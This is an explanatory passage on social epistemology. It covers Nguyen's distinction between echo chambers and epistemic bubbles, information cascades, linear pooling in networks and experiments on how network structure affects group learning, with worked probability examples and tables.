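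| How the ten came to agree | Results behind it | Odds should change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people chosen at random investigated separately | 10 for, 0 against | 58 |
| Twenty investigated separately, and the ten with favourable results formed a group | 10 for, 10 against | 1 |
| Ten colleagues investigated, then pooled their results | 7 for, 3 against | 5 |
| One person investigated and nine colleagues followed | 1 for, 0 against | 1.5 |

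When people join a group because they already agree, their evidence can remain fully independent. Each of the ten people in the second row did their own work, and meeting afterwards didn't make that work less independent. But the group is a biased sample, because it leaves out the ten people with unfavourable results. Its unanimity is misleading unless the observer counts them too.

When people come to agree after joining a group, the group may not be missing any dissenters, but its members' opinions are no longer independent. The ten colleagues who pooled their results have good reason for their shared belief, because it rests on ten investigations. But an observer who has heard it from one of them learns nothing more by asking the other nine. If nine of them had merely followed the tenth, the belief would rest on only one investigation.

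Agreement before joining does not guarantee independence either. Ten people may have read the same persuasive book, adopted its conclusion and then looked for others who had done so. Choosing like-minded company and being influenced by it can also reinforce each other, as in Mäs and Flache's model, where a small chance difference affects whom people talk to, and those conversations enlarge the difference. In Louis and Dubova's model, the communities consist of people who have copied from one another, so their shared theories are partly copies. Goldstone and colleagues' network never changes, so any agreement inside its communities must have developed after the links were in place.

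Separating the two processes in a real community requires knowing what members believed before they joined, and what happened to people who looked into the question and stayed away or left. A snapshot of current links shows neither, so the co-authorship links that Roytburg and Miller counted, for example, could have come from either process.

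## What separates an echo chamber from an epistemic bubble?

A map of who talks to whom also can't show whether people believe what they hear. One person may never hear outside views, while another hears them every day and dismisses them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that these situations, though both are often called echo chambers, work differently and need different remedies.

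Nguyen defines an *epistemic bubble* as a social structure that gives its members inadequate coverage because it leaves out relevant sources, whether or not anyone intends the omission. He imagines a social network made up only of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. They would tell him about new opera and ballet, but he might miss the news that his country was sliding into fascism. Bubbles form when people seek out like-minded sources, or when they get their news from friends they chose because they enjoy their company. Search engines that personalize results can also create bubbles, as can censors.

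An *echo chamber*, in Nguyen's definition, is a community with three features:

- Members trust one another much more than they trust outsiders.
- This gap exists because members regard outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, and give one another very high credibility.
- Membership requires general agreement with some core beliefs, and these include beliefs that support the gap in trust.

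Nguyen adapted the idea of an echo chamber from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, who studied Fox News and the American conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh. They found that Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, gave his listeners a vocabulary of their own, and explained opposing views in ways that cast doubt on the integrity of anyone who held them. According to Nguyen's *Escape the echo chamber*, his listeners still read mainstream and liberal news regularly but did not accept it.

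A community can be a bubble and an echo chamber at once, but either can exist without the other.

### Why exposure helps in one case and not in the other

Members of an epistemic bubble have no particular reason to reject an outside view, so Nguyen thinks hearing one may be enough to change their minds. In an echo chamber, members have reasons to reject outside views before they hear them.

Suppose three people each have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and each reads a newspaper article arguing that it is false. All three update by Bayes' rule, but they have different expectations about critics.

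| Reader's expectation | Credence after reading |
|---|---|
| Such an article is four times as likely to appear if the belief is false | 0.50 |
| Critics would attack the belief whether it was true or false | 0.80 |
| Such an article is twice as likely to appear if the belief is true, because enemies attack people who have found the truth | 0.89 |

The first reader may have been in a bubble, which the article burst. The second was warned to expect criticism and so learns nothing from it. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this kind of forewarning "evidential preemption". The third reader takes criticism as support for the belief. Nguyen calls a set of beliefs with this effect a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism.

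Nguyen's example is a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will make outsiders call the followers lunatics. When outsiders do, the followers see a prediction come true, which Begby thinks gives them some reason to trust the leader more. But it gives them a reason only if they think outsiders would have been less likely to say this had the leader been wrong. Outsiders would dismiss the ghosts whether or not the leader was right, so their reaction shouldn't increase a careful follower's trust.

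Members of an online forum believed in "Pizzagate", a conspiracy theory that leading Democrats ran a child sex trafficking ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington. One member, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle to investigate, found no captive children and gave himself up. Other members concluded that Welch was a paid actor and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy.

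There is better evidence that echo chambers withstand exposure to opposing views than that such exposure strengthens them. Jamieson and Cappella found that listeners' beliefs could survive frequent contact with opposing views, but this doesn't show that the contact made those beliefs stronger.

Bubbles may also be harder to escape than Nguyen suggests, because people have to notice that something is missing. Bouwknegt (2025), in *Understanding epistemic bubbles and echo chambers*, a master's thesis from Leiden University, cites a study in which Emily Sullivan and colleagues rated the positions of Twitter users who discussed vaccine safety. The ratings were based on how many sources each user had, how independent those sources were and how much their views varied. The study found 15% of users in a good position, 51% in a poor one and 34% in a very poor one. The main problem for the users in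 a very poor position was that their sources depended on one another, which is difficult for a user to see.

### Good reasoning with bad results

Nguyen thinks people in bubbles are often to blame for not looking further. He is more lenient towards some members of echo chambers, because good habits of inquiry can lead them to worse beliefs. He describes a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. The teenager reasonably trusted them as a child, and now seeks out new sources and checks each one against everything learned so far. But this includes the belief that outsiders lie, so the more sources the teenager investigates, the more reasons there seem to be to distrust them.

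The philosopher Quassim Cassam explains conspiracy beliefs differently. His fictional example, Oliver, thinks the September 11 attacks were an inside job because he is gullible, cynical and prejudiced. Nguyen accepts that such beliefs can come from these faults, but the teenager has none of them.

The teenager's one mistake is letting the order of the evidence affect their beliefs. Somebody who grew up elsewhere and encountered the echo chamber later would probably have seen its flaws, even if both eventually heard the same arguments. O'Connor and Weatherall's distrustful agents have the same weakness, since they can reach opposite conclusions from the same reports heard in a different order.

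Reconsidering one belief at a time doesn't help, because all the others support it. If the teenager wonders whether a newspaper might be honest, all their other beliefs about the press suggest that it isn't. Nguyen therefore proposes a "social epistemic reboot", in which the person suspends all their beliefs, especially those about whom to trust, and starts again by trusting every source equally. Descartes also wanted to start again from nothing, but he would accept only what was certain, whereas Nguyen's method allows people to rely on what others tell them, which he thinks nobody can avoid.

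Nguyen admits that this may be too much to expect of anyone, and that members of an echo chamber seldom see a reason to try. His example of someone who escaped is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father had groomed Black from childhood to lead the movement. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, kept inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black came to trust Stevenson, left the movement and spent years building a new view of the world. Nguyen concludes that outsiders should try to restore trust before they present facts. One case can't show how often this works, and Nguyen leaves open how anyone could do it reliably.

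### Translating the terms into models

Bouwknegt's thesis translates Nguyen's terms into network models. An agent is in a bubble if it is linked only to agents who think alike, while others in the network disagree. Nobody is in a bubble in a complete network, since every agent is linked to every other. Echo chambers correspond to models in which trust falls as beliefs diverge. O'Connor and Weatherall's model is a clear case because the community can split even though every agent sees all the data. In their anti-updating version, agents move away from what a distrusted colleague reports, which comes close to Nguyen's disagreement reinforcement.

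Missing links don't always make a bubble, however, because Nguyen's definition requires inadequate coverage, which can't be judged from the number of links alone. Each agent in Zollman's cycle hears from only two others, yet the cycle reached the truth at least as often as the complete network.

Other models show how one structure can produce the other. Bouwknegt describes one by Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch with 50 to 1,000 agents. Each agent stops listening to anyone whose opinion is too far from its own and looks for someone closer. This distrust removes links between agents, so the echo chamber creates a bubble. In a model by Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, a chance difference in exposure leads to a difference in trust. All the agents start undecided and trust each other equally, but some happen to see misleading evidence early on. They begin to trust those who agree with them and end up in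 a group that firmly believes something false.

In Madsen and colleagues' model, echo chambers were more likely when the network was larger and when agents could search more of it, probably because agents with extreme views could then find one another. Bouwknegt concludes from this in *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* that the internet could show people a wider range of opinions and still produce more echo chambers.

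These models also fill a gap in Nguyen's account. His one detailed example of a blameless member is someone who grew up in an echo chamber, but most members presumably join later. Bouwknegt argues that adults can end up in one simply by giving more trust to people who agree with them, which is often sensible.

### What the models leave out

The most important omission from the trust models is deliberate discrediting, since nobody in them attacks anyone else's reputation. Nguyen thinks somebody usually sets up an echo chamber on purpose, or at least maintains it, because it gives them power over what members believe. The closest thing Bouwknegt mentions is a model by Weatherall and colleagues in which "propagandists" can lead others to a false conclusion by sharing only the results that suit them, but don't tell people whom to distrust.

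Bouwknegt draws the opposite lesson from the omission, arguing that if echo chambers form in models without malicious agents, they don't need a malicious founder. Pizzagate, which spread largely through small anonymous accounts, seems to be a real example. But how-possibly models like these don't show how often real echo chambers arise without a manipulator.

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents also distrust others without any explanation of why they are wrong, and can't warn a newcomer about critics in advance. They don't trust anyone too much either, since all of them are honest. By contrast, members of Nguyen's echo chambers give insiders more credibility than they deserve, and with no outsider to point out insiders' mistakes, trust in a leader can grow without limit.

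Finally, the models leave out Nguyen's remedy. Stevenson won Black's trust through kindness, but the agents in these models judge one another only by their beliefs and evidence. An agent in Black's position would have ignored Stevenson, because the two disagreed about almost everything that mattered to the movement.

### Does the account depend too much on belief?

Nguyen's account can seem too cognitive because it explains distrust by what members believe about outsiders' honesty and competence. People may also distrust outsiders because they dislike them. Researchers who study polarization distinguish opposing beliefs from hostile feelings between groups, and groups can be hostile without disagreeing much. If dislike comes first, members may adopt stories about corrupt critics to justify it, and disproving the stories would change little.

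Nguyen partly answers this objection. He cites Jamieson and Cappella's suggestion that people enter echo chambers for the sense of belonging, and his remedy relies on friendship, not argument. So the objection adds a cause of the trust gap that his definition doesn't mention, but the distinction still holds, because not hearing someone is different from hearing and dismissing them, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

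A rival definition puts less weight on distrust. Elzinga (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Audio Signal Processing*, argues that the echo defines an echo chamber, meaning that beliefs come back to members reinforced. On this view, missing voices and distrust both help to sustain echo chambers, but neither is part of the definition. One advantage is that this doesn't imply that everyone who used the term for missing voices was badly mistaken. The definition also suits cases like Madsen and colleagues' model, where distrust and missing links develop together.

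Nguyen's definition is more useful for choosing a remedy. Beliefs may echo in both structures, but extra sources can correct the beliefs in an epistemic bubble and may do nothing in an echo chamber. Bouwknegt found that most empirical studies of "echo chambers" measure exposure, such as who interacts with whom on Twitter, and not trust. Such studies can't show whether echo chambers, as Nguyen defines them, exist. The same is true of Roytburg and Miller's count of co-authorship links between AI safety and AI ethics.

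### Is the structure bad, or only what circulates in it?

When the community in O'Connor and Weatherall's model splits, the agents who are right also distrust the others. If distrust of outsiders is enough to make an echo chamber, they are in one too, even though their beliefs are true. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that the problem with echo chambers is therefore their content, not their structure. She says that somebody who learns about climate change from a reputable scientist gains nothing by also consulting a denier, and may pick up false beliefs.

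Ranalli and Malcom (2023), in *What's so bad about echo chambers?*, reply that people need more than true beliefs. Even an echo chamber full of true beliefs leaves its members worse off as thinkers, because people who never engage seriously with critics can't develop reasons that would answer them. Their analogy is a clothing factory, which needs good machines and trained staff as well as good cloth.

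Lackey's advice also works only for someone who already knows which source is reliable, and the denier is just as sure of having found one. Sheeks (2022) argues in *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* that even if a bubble can be good in some sense, people should try to get out of it, partly because nobody can know a bubble is good without leaving it, at least for a while.

In their 2025 article *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham accept that point but deny that a good thinker has to check every bubble. They extend Lackey's argument, claiming that echo chambers are everywhere and that people need them. They test existing definitions, including Nguyen's, on a university chemistry department, a local LGBT group and the customers of a corner shop. Each group shares core beliefs, reinforces them in daily life and discredits people who reject them. If a man walks into the shop and declares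 that money isn't real, a customer may laugh about him at home, and the mockery strengthens her belief in money.

Carey and Ventham think such habits are necessary because people have limited time. They cite a 1944 manual in which American intelligence advised saboteurs to reopen decisions made at an earlier meeting. Someone determined never to be in an echo chamber might do much the same. Carey and Ventham suggest that philosophers drop the term and ask narrower questions, such as when it is right to distrust someone.

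The corner shop example applies Nguyen's definition too broadly. The customers have no shared belief that people who shop elsewhere are dishonest, and they laugh at one man for one absurd claim. The LGBT group is a harder case, because Nguyen himself also distrusts people for a belief they hold. He says he would discredit, on all social and moral topics, anyone who favours sexual orientation conversion therapy. His formal definition requires a gap in trust and beliefs that support it, but it doesn't require the distrust to be undeserved. Carey and Ventham are right that it therefore covers some healthy groups.

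### Doctors and quacks

Medical researchers ignore most people who have theories about medicine, and they couldn't do their work otherwise. *Am I in an echo chamber?* (2018), a Cardiff University blog post that uses Nguyen's distinction, concludes that whether a group is an echo chamber depends on why it distrusts outsiders, not just on whether it does. An echo chamber dismisses them because they are outsiders, while a healthy profession tries to dismiss people who are unreliable. The profession's journals and positions are supposedly open to anyone who demonstrates enough knowledge.

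Members of an echo chamber may not be able to tell whether their distrust of outsiders is justified, because the echo chamber gives them reasons for it. Sometimes such reasons are good. The philosopher Heather Battaly argues that closed-mindedness can be a virtue in a society full of propaganda, and an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany was right to distrust most of what other people said. But many echo chambers also describe the outside world as full of propaganda.

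An observer can learn more from how a community responds when someone competent contradicts a core belief. When Warren and Marshall blamed a bacterium for stomach ulcers, the medical profession eventually accepted their evidence. Being doctors made this easier, but they did not have to accept the prevailing theory to be heard, whereas members of an echo chamber would have found them credible only if they agreed.

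### Signs that tell them apart

As a quick check, Nguyen suggests asking whether a community's belief system undermines the trustworthiness of any outsider who rejects its central beliefs. The table breaks this down into things an observer could look for. The first two rows can't distinguish an echo chamber from a profession that knows the objections and has good answers to them. The last two rows are more useful here because they show whether someone can disagree and still be trusted.

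| What to look for | Epistemic bubble | Echo chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Do members know the opposing case? | Much of it is new to them | They have heard it and have a reason ready for dismissing it |
| What happens when they follow opposing sources for a while? | Some change their minds | Few do, and some may become more confident |
| What do members learn about critics in advance? | Little or nothing | That critics are corrupt, dishonest or under someone's control |
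| What happens to a respected member who gives up a core belief? | Others still trust that person on other subjects | That person loses credibility on everything |
| How do members treat sound evidence from an outsider who disagrees? | They consider it once they see it | They reject it because of who produced it |

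## What happens when opinions circulate and no new evidence arrives?

A group whose members all hear and trust one another can still settle on a false belief if they share only their conclusions. In the bandit models, evidence about the disputed option keeps arriving as long as somebody tests it. In many discussions, however, people read or observe something on their own, form an opinion, and from then on hear only one another's opinions.

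Theorists have studied two main versions of this situation. In models of information cascades, people each speak once, in turn, and reason perfectly about what they have heard. In linear pooling, people talk to their contacts repeatedly and average the opinions they hear.

### Following the people in front

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion favours restaurant A by 51% to 49%, and each person also has a private tip. The tips are all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses it.

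The second person infers that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, so she goes by general opinion and chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

This is an information cascade, in which people rationally follow earlier choices and so stop revealing their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently described the same effect. Nobody in either model copies others to fit in.

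### The fourth person's decision

Zollman gives the example of a bag of marbles that are mostly red or mostly blue. Each person privately draws three marbles, then announces which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but has heard the first three all announce red.

Suppose the bag is equally likely to be two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and everyone puts their marbles back. Each red marble doubles the odds that the bag is mostly red, and each blue marble halves them. The fourth person's own blue marble puts the odds at 1 to 2, but that person also has the three announcements to consider.

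1. The first person had only their own draw to go on, so they must have drawn at least two red marbles. The chance of that is 20/27 if the bag is mostly red and 7/27 if it is mostly blue. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds on red by 20/7, or about 2.86, which already outweighs the fourth person's draw.
2. The second person, having heard the first, would have announced red after any draw except three blue marbles. The chance of avoiding that draw is 26/27 with a mostly red bag and 19/27 with a mostly blue one, so this announcement multiplies the odds by only 1.37.
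3. The third person was in a similar position, so their announcement also multiplies the odds by 1.37.

Together, the announcements put the odds on red at about 5.35 to 1. The fourth person's draw halves this to 2.68 to 1, a credence of about 0.73, so he announces red even though his own marbles favor blue. The fifth person learns only that the fourth did not draw three blue marbles.

If the fifth person also announces red, the odds from the announcements alone reach 10 to 1. Even drawing three blue marbles would only divide those odds by 8, so the sixth person will announce red whatever they draw. From then on, the announcements carry no information. The hundredth person starts from the same credence as the sixth, about 0.91, despite having heard 94 more people agree. If the bag is mostly blue, the first five people will all announce red about 6% of the time, and everyone after them will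 then announce red too.

### How little evidence a cascade needs

In the simplest model in the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, each person receives one private signal about whether to adopt something new. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. If the first two people make the same choice, the third person ignores their own signal and makes that choice too.

Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time. The first two people then both choose correctly in 48% of cases and both choose wrongly in 28%. In the other 24% they choose differently, their choices cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore starts sooner or later, and it is correct with probability 48/76, or about 63%. For signals of accuracy *p*, the general formula is

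p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The table compares this with what people could achieve alone or by pooling their signals.

| Accuracy of one signal | Chance that the cascade is correct | Chance that the majority of 99 signals is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 58% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 75% | 81% | over 99.9% |

Watching other people's choices is almost useless when signals are weak, which is when people most need help. However accurate the signals are, watching choices brings less than half the improvement that people would eventually get from seeing the signals themselves. For example, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

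The outcome also depends on the order in which people act. If the first two signals favour adoption and the next two oppose it, everyone adopts, but everyone rejects if the same four signals arrive in reverse order.

When people decide in turn, a slightly better-informed first person can make the group less accurate. If the first person's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second person will always follow the first, and so will the rest. The whole group is then right 61% of the time, compared with 63% if everyone's signal were right 60% of the time. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which stopped the junior judges from following the senior ones.

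### When cascades break

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. In the simple model, even one public signal that is weaker than a private one can make the next person use their own signal again. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. In the 1992 paper, this chance rises to 86% if, on average, one additional signal becomes public over the whole sequence, and to 98% if ten do.

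Unlike members of an echo chamber, people in a cascade will accept contrary evidence and may change course immediately. A long-standing consensus can therefore collapse quickly, and the number of people who have joined it is a poor indicator of how firm it is.

*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) identifies a condition under which a group corrects itself without any public announcement. However many people agree, there must be some chance that another person will receive private evidence strong enough to outweigh their agreement. A limit of three marbles fails this condition because three marbles can change the odds by a factor of at most 8. A limit of thirty would also fail it, though the group would be much more confident, and less often wrong, before a cascade began.

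If there were no limit to how strong one person's evidence could be, somebody would eventually draw enough blue marbles to announce that a false consensus was wrong. Listeners would know how strong that person's evidence must have been and would take the announcement seriously. Mohseni and Williams needed a similar assumption for their proof about conformists. If very strong evidence is rare, a correction could take a long time.

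Smith and Sørensen also found that learning can fail even when people don't all act alike. When people want different things, they may keep splitting between two options in a way that means nobody can learn from their choices which is better.

### Averaging the same opinions repeatedly

People in a cascade need to work out why each earlier person acted as they did. This quickly becomes impractical in a large network where everyone talks to several others. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simpler rule, now known as linear pooling, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their contacts' opinions and, usually, their own.

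Averaging people's estimates is a good way to combine their evidence in the first round, if that evidence is independent. The problem starts in the second round, when a contact's opinion already includes opinions the listener has heard.

A star-shaped network of five people illustrates the problem. The central person is in contact with the other four, who have no contact with one another. Everybody gives equal weight to their own opinion and each contact's. The central person starts with a credence of 0.9 in some claim, and the others start at 0.2.

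| Round | Centre | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Eventually | 0.47 | 0.47 |

After one round the centre has reached 0.34, the average of all five first opinions, and should stop there. But each of the other four has moved halfway towards the centre's original 0.9, so in the second round the centre hears its own first opinion back from four people and treats it as new evidence. After that round, its first opinion accounts for 44% of its current one, instead of the 20% it would have if all five first opinions counted equally.

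Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that when contact is mutual and people divide their attention equally, each person's influence on the final opinion is proportional to the number of people they listen to, including themselves. The centre listens to five people and each of the other four listens to two, for a total of 13. The centre's first opinion therefore gets 5/13 of the final weight, or 38%, and each of the others gets 2/13, or 15%. In a complete network everyone listens to all five, so each first opinion gets 1/5, and the group agrees on 0.34 after one round.

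These weights do not change from round to round. The centre gives a fifth of its attention to itself, and each of the four others gives it half of theirs, so its influence is 1/5 × 5/13 + 4 × 1/2 × 2/13, which is again 5/13. In general, a person has more influence when the people who listen to them are influential.

Unequal weights do no harm if they match how much people know. The star's weights would be ideal if the person at the centre had evidence two and a half times as informative as anyone else's. But the person at the centre gets that weight even if they know no more than the others.

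### When a large group gets it right

In a star of five equally informed people, the consensus is about as accurate as the average of four independent opinions, so little accuracy is lost. In a star of a thousand, the centre still has a third of the final weight. The consensus is therefore only about as accurate as the average of nine independent opinions, and adding more people hardly improves it.

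Golub and Jackson assume that people's first opinions are independent and correct on average, though each contains some error. They prove that as such a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Otherwise that person's error never averages out, however many other people take part.

The condition can fail even if nobody dominates the conversation. Suppose every other member of a community gives three commentators a combined 10% or more of their attention. The three will then have at least 1/11 (about 9%) of the final weight, however large the community is, so at least one of them will have 3% or more. The attention can also be indirect, as when people listen to someone who listens to the commentators.

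The condition works only if the first opinions are correct on average. If everyone began with the same bias, a perfectly equal network would reproduce that bias exactly. Golub and Jackson also note that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy, so quick agreement doesn't show whether a group is right.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) named the underlying mistake "persuasion bias". People with this bias don't allow for the possibility that some of what they hear is repetition. A person's influence on the group then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

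DeMarzo and colleagues also show that persuasion bias can reduce disagreement on many issues to a single left-right spectrum. If two groups talk mostly among themselves, differences inside each group disappear quickly, while the difference between the groups lasts much longer. Since this happens on every issue they discuss, a person's opinion on one issue soon predicts their opinions on the others. Weatherall and O'Connor explained linked beliefs by distrust, but in this model beliefs become linked even though people's trust in one another never changes.

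### Why dense networks do well here

In Zollman's bandit simulations, ten agents in a complete network did worse than ten in a cycle because bad early results could stop everyone from testing the better option. With linear pooling, all the evidence is there at the start, so the network can affect only how well the group combines it.

A complete network and a cycle both give every first opinion the same weight, so they end up equally accurate. The complete network reaches agreement in one round, whereas ten people in a cycle may need about 34 rounds to reduce their differences to 1% of the original size. A star has fewer links than either network and is less accurate than both, so removing links can reduce accuracy if it leaves one person at the center.

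Stubborn people also have opposite effects in the two settings. Golub and Jackson point out that one person who persists with a good option can rescue a community facing a bandit problem. With linear pooling, a person who never changes their mind gradually pulls everyone else to their opinion, right or wrong, as long as everyone else is connected to that person and nobody else is equally stubborn.

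A community that is combining evidence it already has should therefore worry less about having too many links between members than about a few people having too much influence and several opinions coming from one source.

### Sharing evidence and recording first estimates

Cascades and double counting both happen because people share their conclusions without the evidence behind them. If the people drawing marbles announced their draws instead of the colour they guessed, the fourth person's two blue marbles would count as much as anyone else's. The shared evidence would keep growing, and the group would eventually be almost certain to get the answer right.

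People can achieve much the same by stating a credence. Suppose the first person says 67% red and the second says 50%. Listeners can work out that the second person drew two blue marbles and one red. Under the original rules, that person would have announced red, which would have hidden the draw.

A few extra choices may not be enough, however. In an example in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people have signals that are right 70% of the time, and they choose the option closest to their credence. If they can choose only 0 or 1, the first choice reveals the first person's signal. If they can also choose 0.5, the first person will choose it after either signal, because it is the nearest option to a credence of either 0.3 or 0.7. Everyone after them also chooses 0.5, so nobody learns anything from other people's choices.

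Recording estimates before discussion also preserves people's evidence. Banerjee observes that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Suppose fifteen people write down their choices separately, each with a signal that is right 60% of the time. Someone who follows the majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 63% in an ordinary cascade. The fifteen lose the small benefit of watching one another, but everyone after them gains much more.

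If everyone in the star records an opinion before hearing the others, the group can average those opinions once and stop at 0.34. The centre then gets no extra weight from hearing its own opinion repeated.

A group cannot tell from written estimates whether people relied on the same source. Suppose three people have credences of 0.9 because they read the same report, and two others each reach 0.3 through separate investigations. The average of the five estimates is 0.66. If the group counts the report once and gives it the same weight as each investigation, the average is 0.50. The group would have to ask people for their reasons to discover that it has three pieces of evidence, not five.

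## Do experiments and real scientific fields behave as the models say?

The agents in these models follow simple rules that the modelers chose. To find out whether people behave similarly, experimenters put volunteers into artificial networks, control who sees whose work, and measure how well each group does. Zollman points out that a model's prediction about groups can be right even if its assumptions about individuals are wrong, so both need testing.

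### Searching for the best solution

Most group experiments on search use a landscape problem. People choose among hundreds or thousands of options, rather than the two in a simple bandit problem, and similar options usually have similar payoffs. Anyone who keeps moving uphill will find the best option if the landscape has a single peak, but a group can get stuck on a lower peak if there are several.

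In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers and showed each guess's score to the guesser and the guesser's neighbours. The best network depended on the problem. In Mason and colleagues' 2005 conference paper of the same name, complete networks were fastest on easy problems, but small-world networks, which have tight cliques, were fastest on hard ones. Goldstone explained in a Newswise release that one clique could be developing one answer while another developed a different one.

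In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) found instead that groups did better in efficient networks, where information needs few steps to get from one person to another. In their 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for the spot with the highest payoff. Efficient networks did better even though the map had features that were supposed to favour inefficient ones. This result contradicts Zollman, who lists the experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helped.

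Mason and Watts's result is nevertheless weak evidence against the Zollman effect, because their eight networks all had the same connectivity. Everyone had three neighbours, so each network had 24 of the 120 possible links (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026, *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*). The networks differed in the average number of steps between two people, which ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Ranking them by clustering gives a similar order to ranking them by this average, and in Zollman's simulations more clustering also made groups less reliable.

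The task differed from a bandit problem too. People earned points in each of 15 rounds, which rewarded speed as well as eventually finding the best spot. One visit to a spot revealed how many points it was worth, so unlucky results could not make a group abandon the best spot after finding it.

In a study by He and colleagues, groups of 16 language-model agents did the same task. The network, which determined whose results each agent could see, made no significant difference until the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first spot at random. Adding that sentence, so that the agents started in different places, raised payoffs by more than three times the estimated difference between the eight networks.

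### Groups that work apart and then meet

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a task in which the best solutions required two separate lines of discovery. The participants were 144 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*. They worked in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts to improve a virtual remedy by combining three ingredients. Some combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible. These discoveries formed two paths, A and B. A player could take three steps along either path without exploring the other, but the fourth step required the third ingredient from both.

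In the fully connected groups, everyone saw all five colleagues' remedies after each attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs. Members saw only their partner's remedies at first, but from the 36th attempt on, individuals occasionally visited another pair.

| Result | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Completed three steps on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
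| Completed three steps on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Completed both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the network had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 200 chance of all seven successes occurring in the same condition. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 attempts. People quickly adopted successful ingredients, so the whole group followed one path and had no immediate reason to start on the other. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path.

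Derex and Boyd designed their task so that groups would benefit from variety. On Mason and Watts's map, a person could jump from any spot to any other, so a group stuck on a minor peak could still find a higher one by luck. Derex and Boyd think this difference between the tasks explains the conflicting results. They also note that, outside the laboratory, small isolated groups can lose knowledge, which could not easily happen in their experiment.

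The pairs benefited from working apart because they later met, so the experiment supports having several separate teams that compare results, not one community that keeps to itself. According to He and colleagues, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer also found that intermittent communication can work better than constant communication. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a possible real example. The BaYaka, a hunter-gatherer people, use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual in the study the paper cites knew all of them.

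The experiment in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) is the closest to Zollman's comparison because its networks differed in connectivity as well as path length. In 16 competitions, data scientists tried to improve statistical models. Each trial gave the same problem to two randomly assigned teams, one in an efficient network and the other in an inefficient one. The team in the inefficient network found better solutions in every trial. Participants adopted other people's solutions only when these were better than their own, and Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations had also favoured poorly connected groups when people copied the best solution they could see.

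How people use their contacts may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) modelled people who could either copy a more successful contact or work with a contact to find something new. Inefficient networks did better when people mostly copied, and highly connected networks did better when people mostly collaborated. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working independently. In highly connected networks, people could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

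### Combining estimates

Linear pooling predicts that a group's estimate will move towards the first opinions of its best-connected members. Two experiments that Zollman reviews, by Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), confirmed this. According to Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, the dominance of central members in the second experiment made group estimates less accurate on average. That experiment also suggested that people in a decentralized network may do better than people who don't communicate. Linear pooling with equal influence can't explain such an improvement, because it leaves the group's average unchanged. One possible explanation is that better-informed people changed their estimates less.

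Central members may do less harm when a group is searching for a solution. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports that centralization helps when links run both ways, but not in the one-way networks typical of online life, where a small core has many followers.

Linear pooling also predicts that if everyone is equally well informed, a complete network should be among the best at combining their estimates. But in one of the experiments by Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson (2015), a small-world network had lower individual and group error than the complete network. Corazzini and colleagues (2012) found, as the model assumes, that people don't properly discount repeated information. However, Zollman says linear pooling can't account for the group results in the study's two networks.

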